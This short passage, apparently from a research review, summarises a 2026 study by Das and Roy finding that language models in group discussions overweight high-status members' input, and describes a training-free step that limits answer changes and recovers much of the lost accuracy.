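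Models can also give a speaker's social status more weight than it deserves as evidence. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, had groups of models discuss problems and varied each member's status separately from its ability. The models gave high-status members extra weight even when the evidence was otherwise identical, especially when that evidence was weak or wrong. Giving more influence to the most capable members improved the groups' accuracy, so status was useful when it reflected ability.

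Das and Roy reduced the harm without training by adding a step that limited how far a model changed its answer when the evidence conflicted with the source's influence. This recovered much of the accuracy that groups had lost by following unreliable high-status members, while still letting the models learn from one another.
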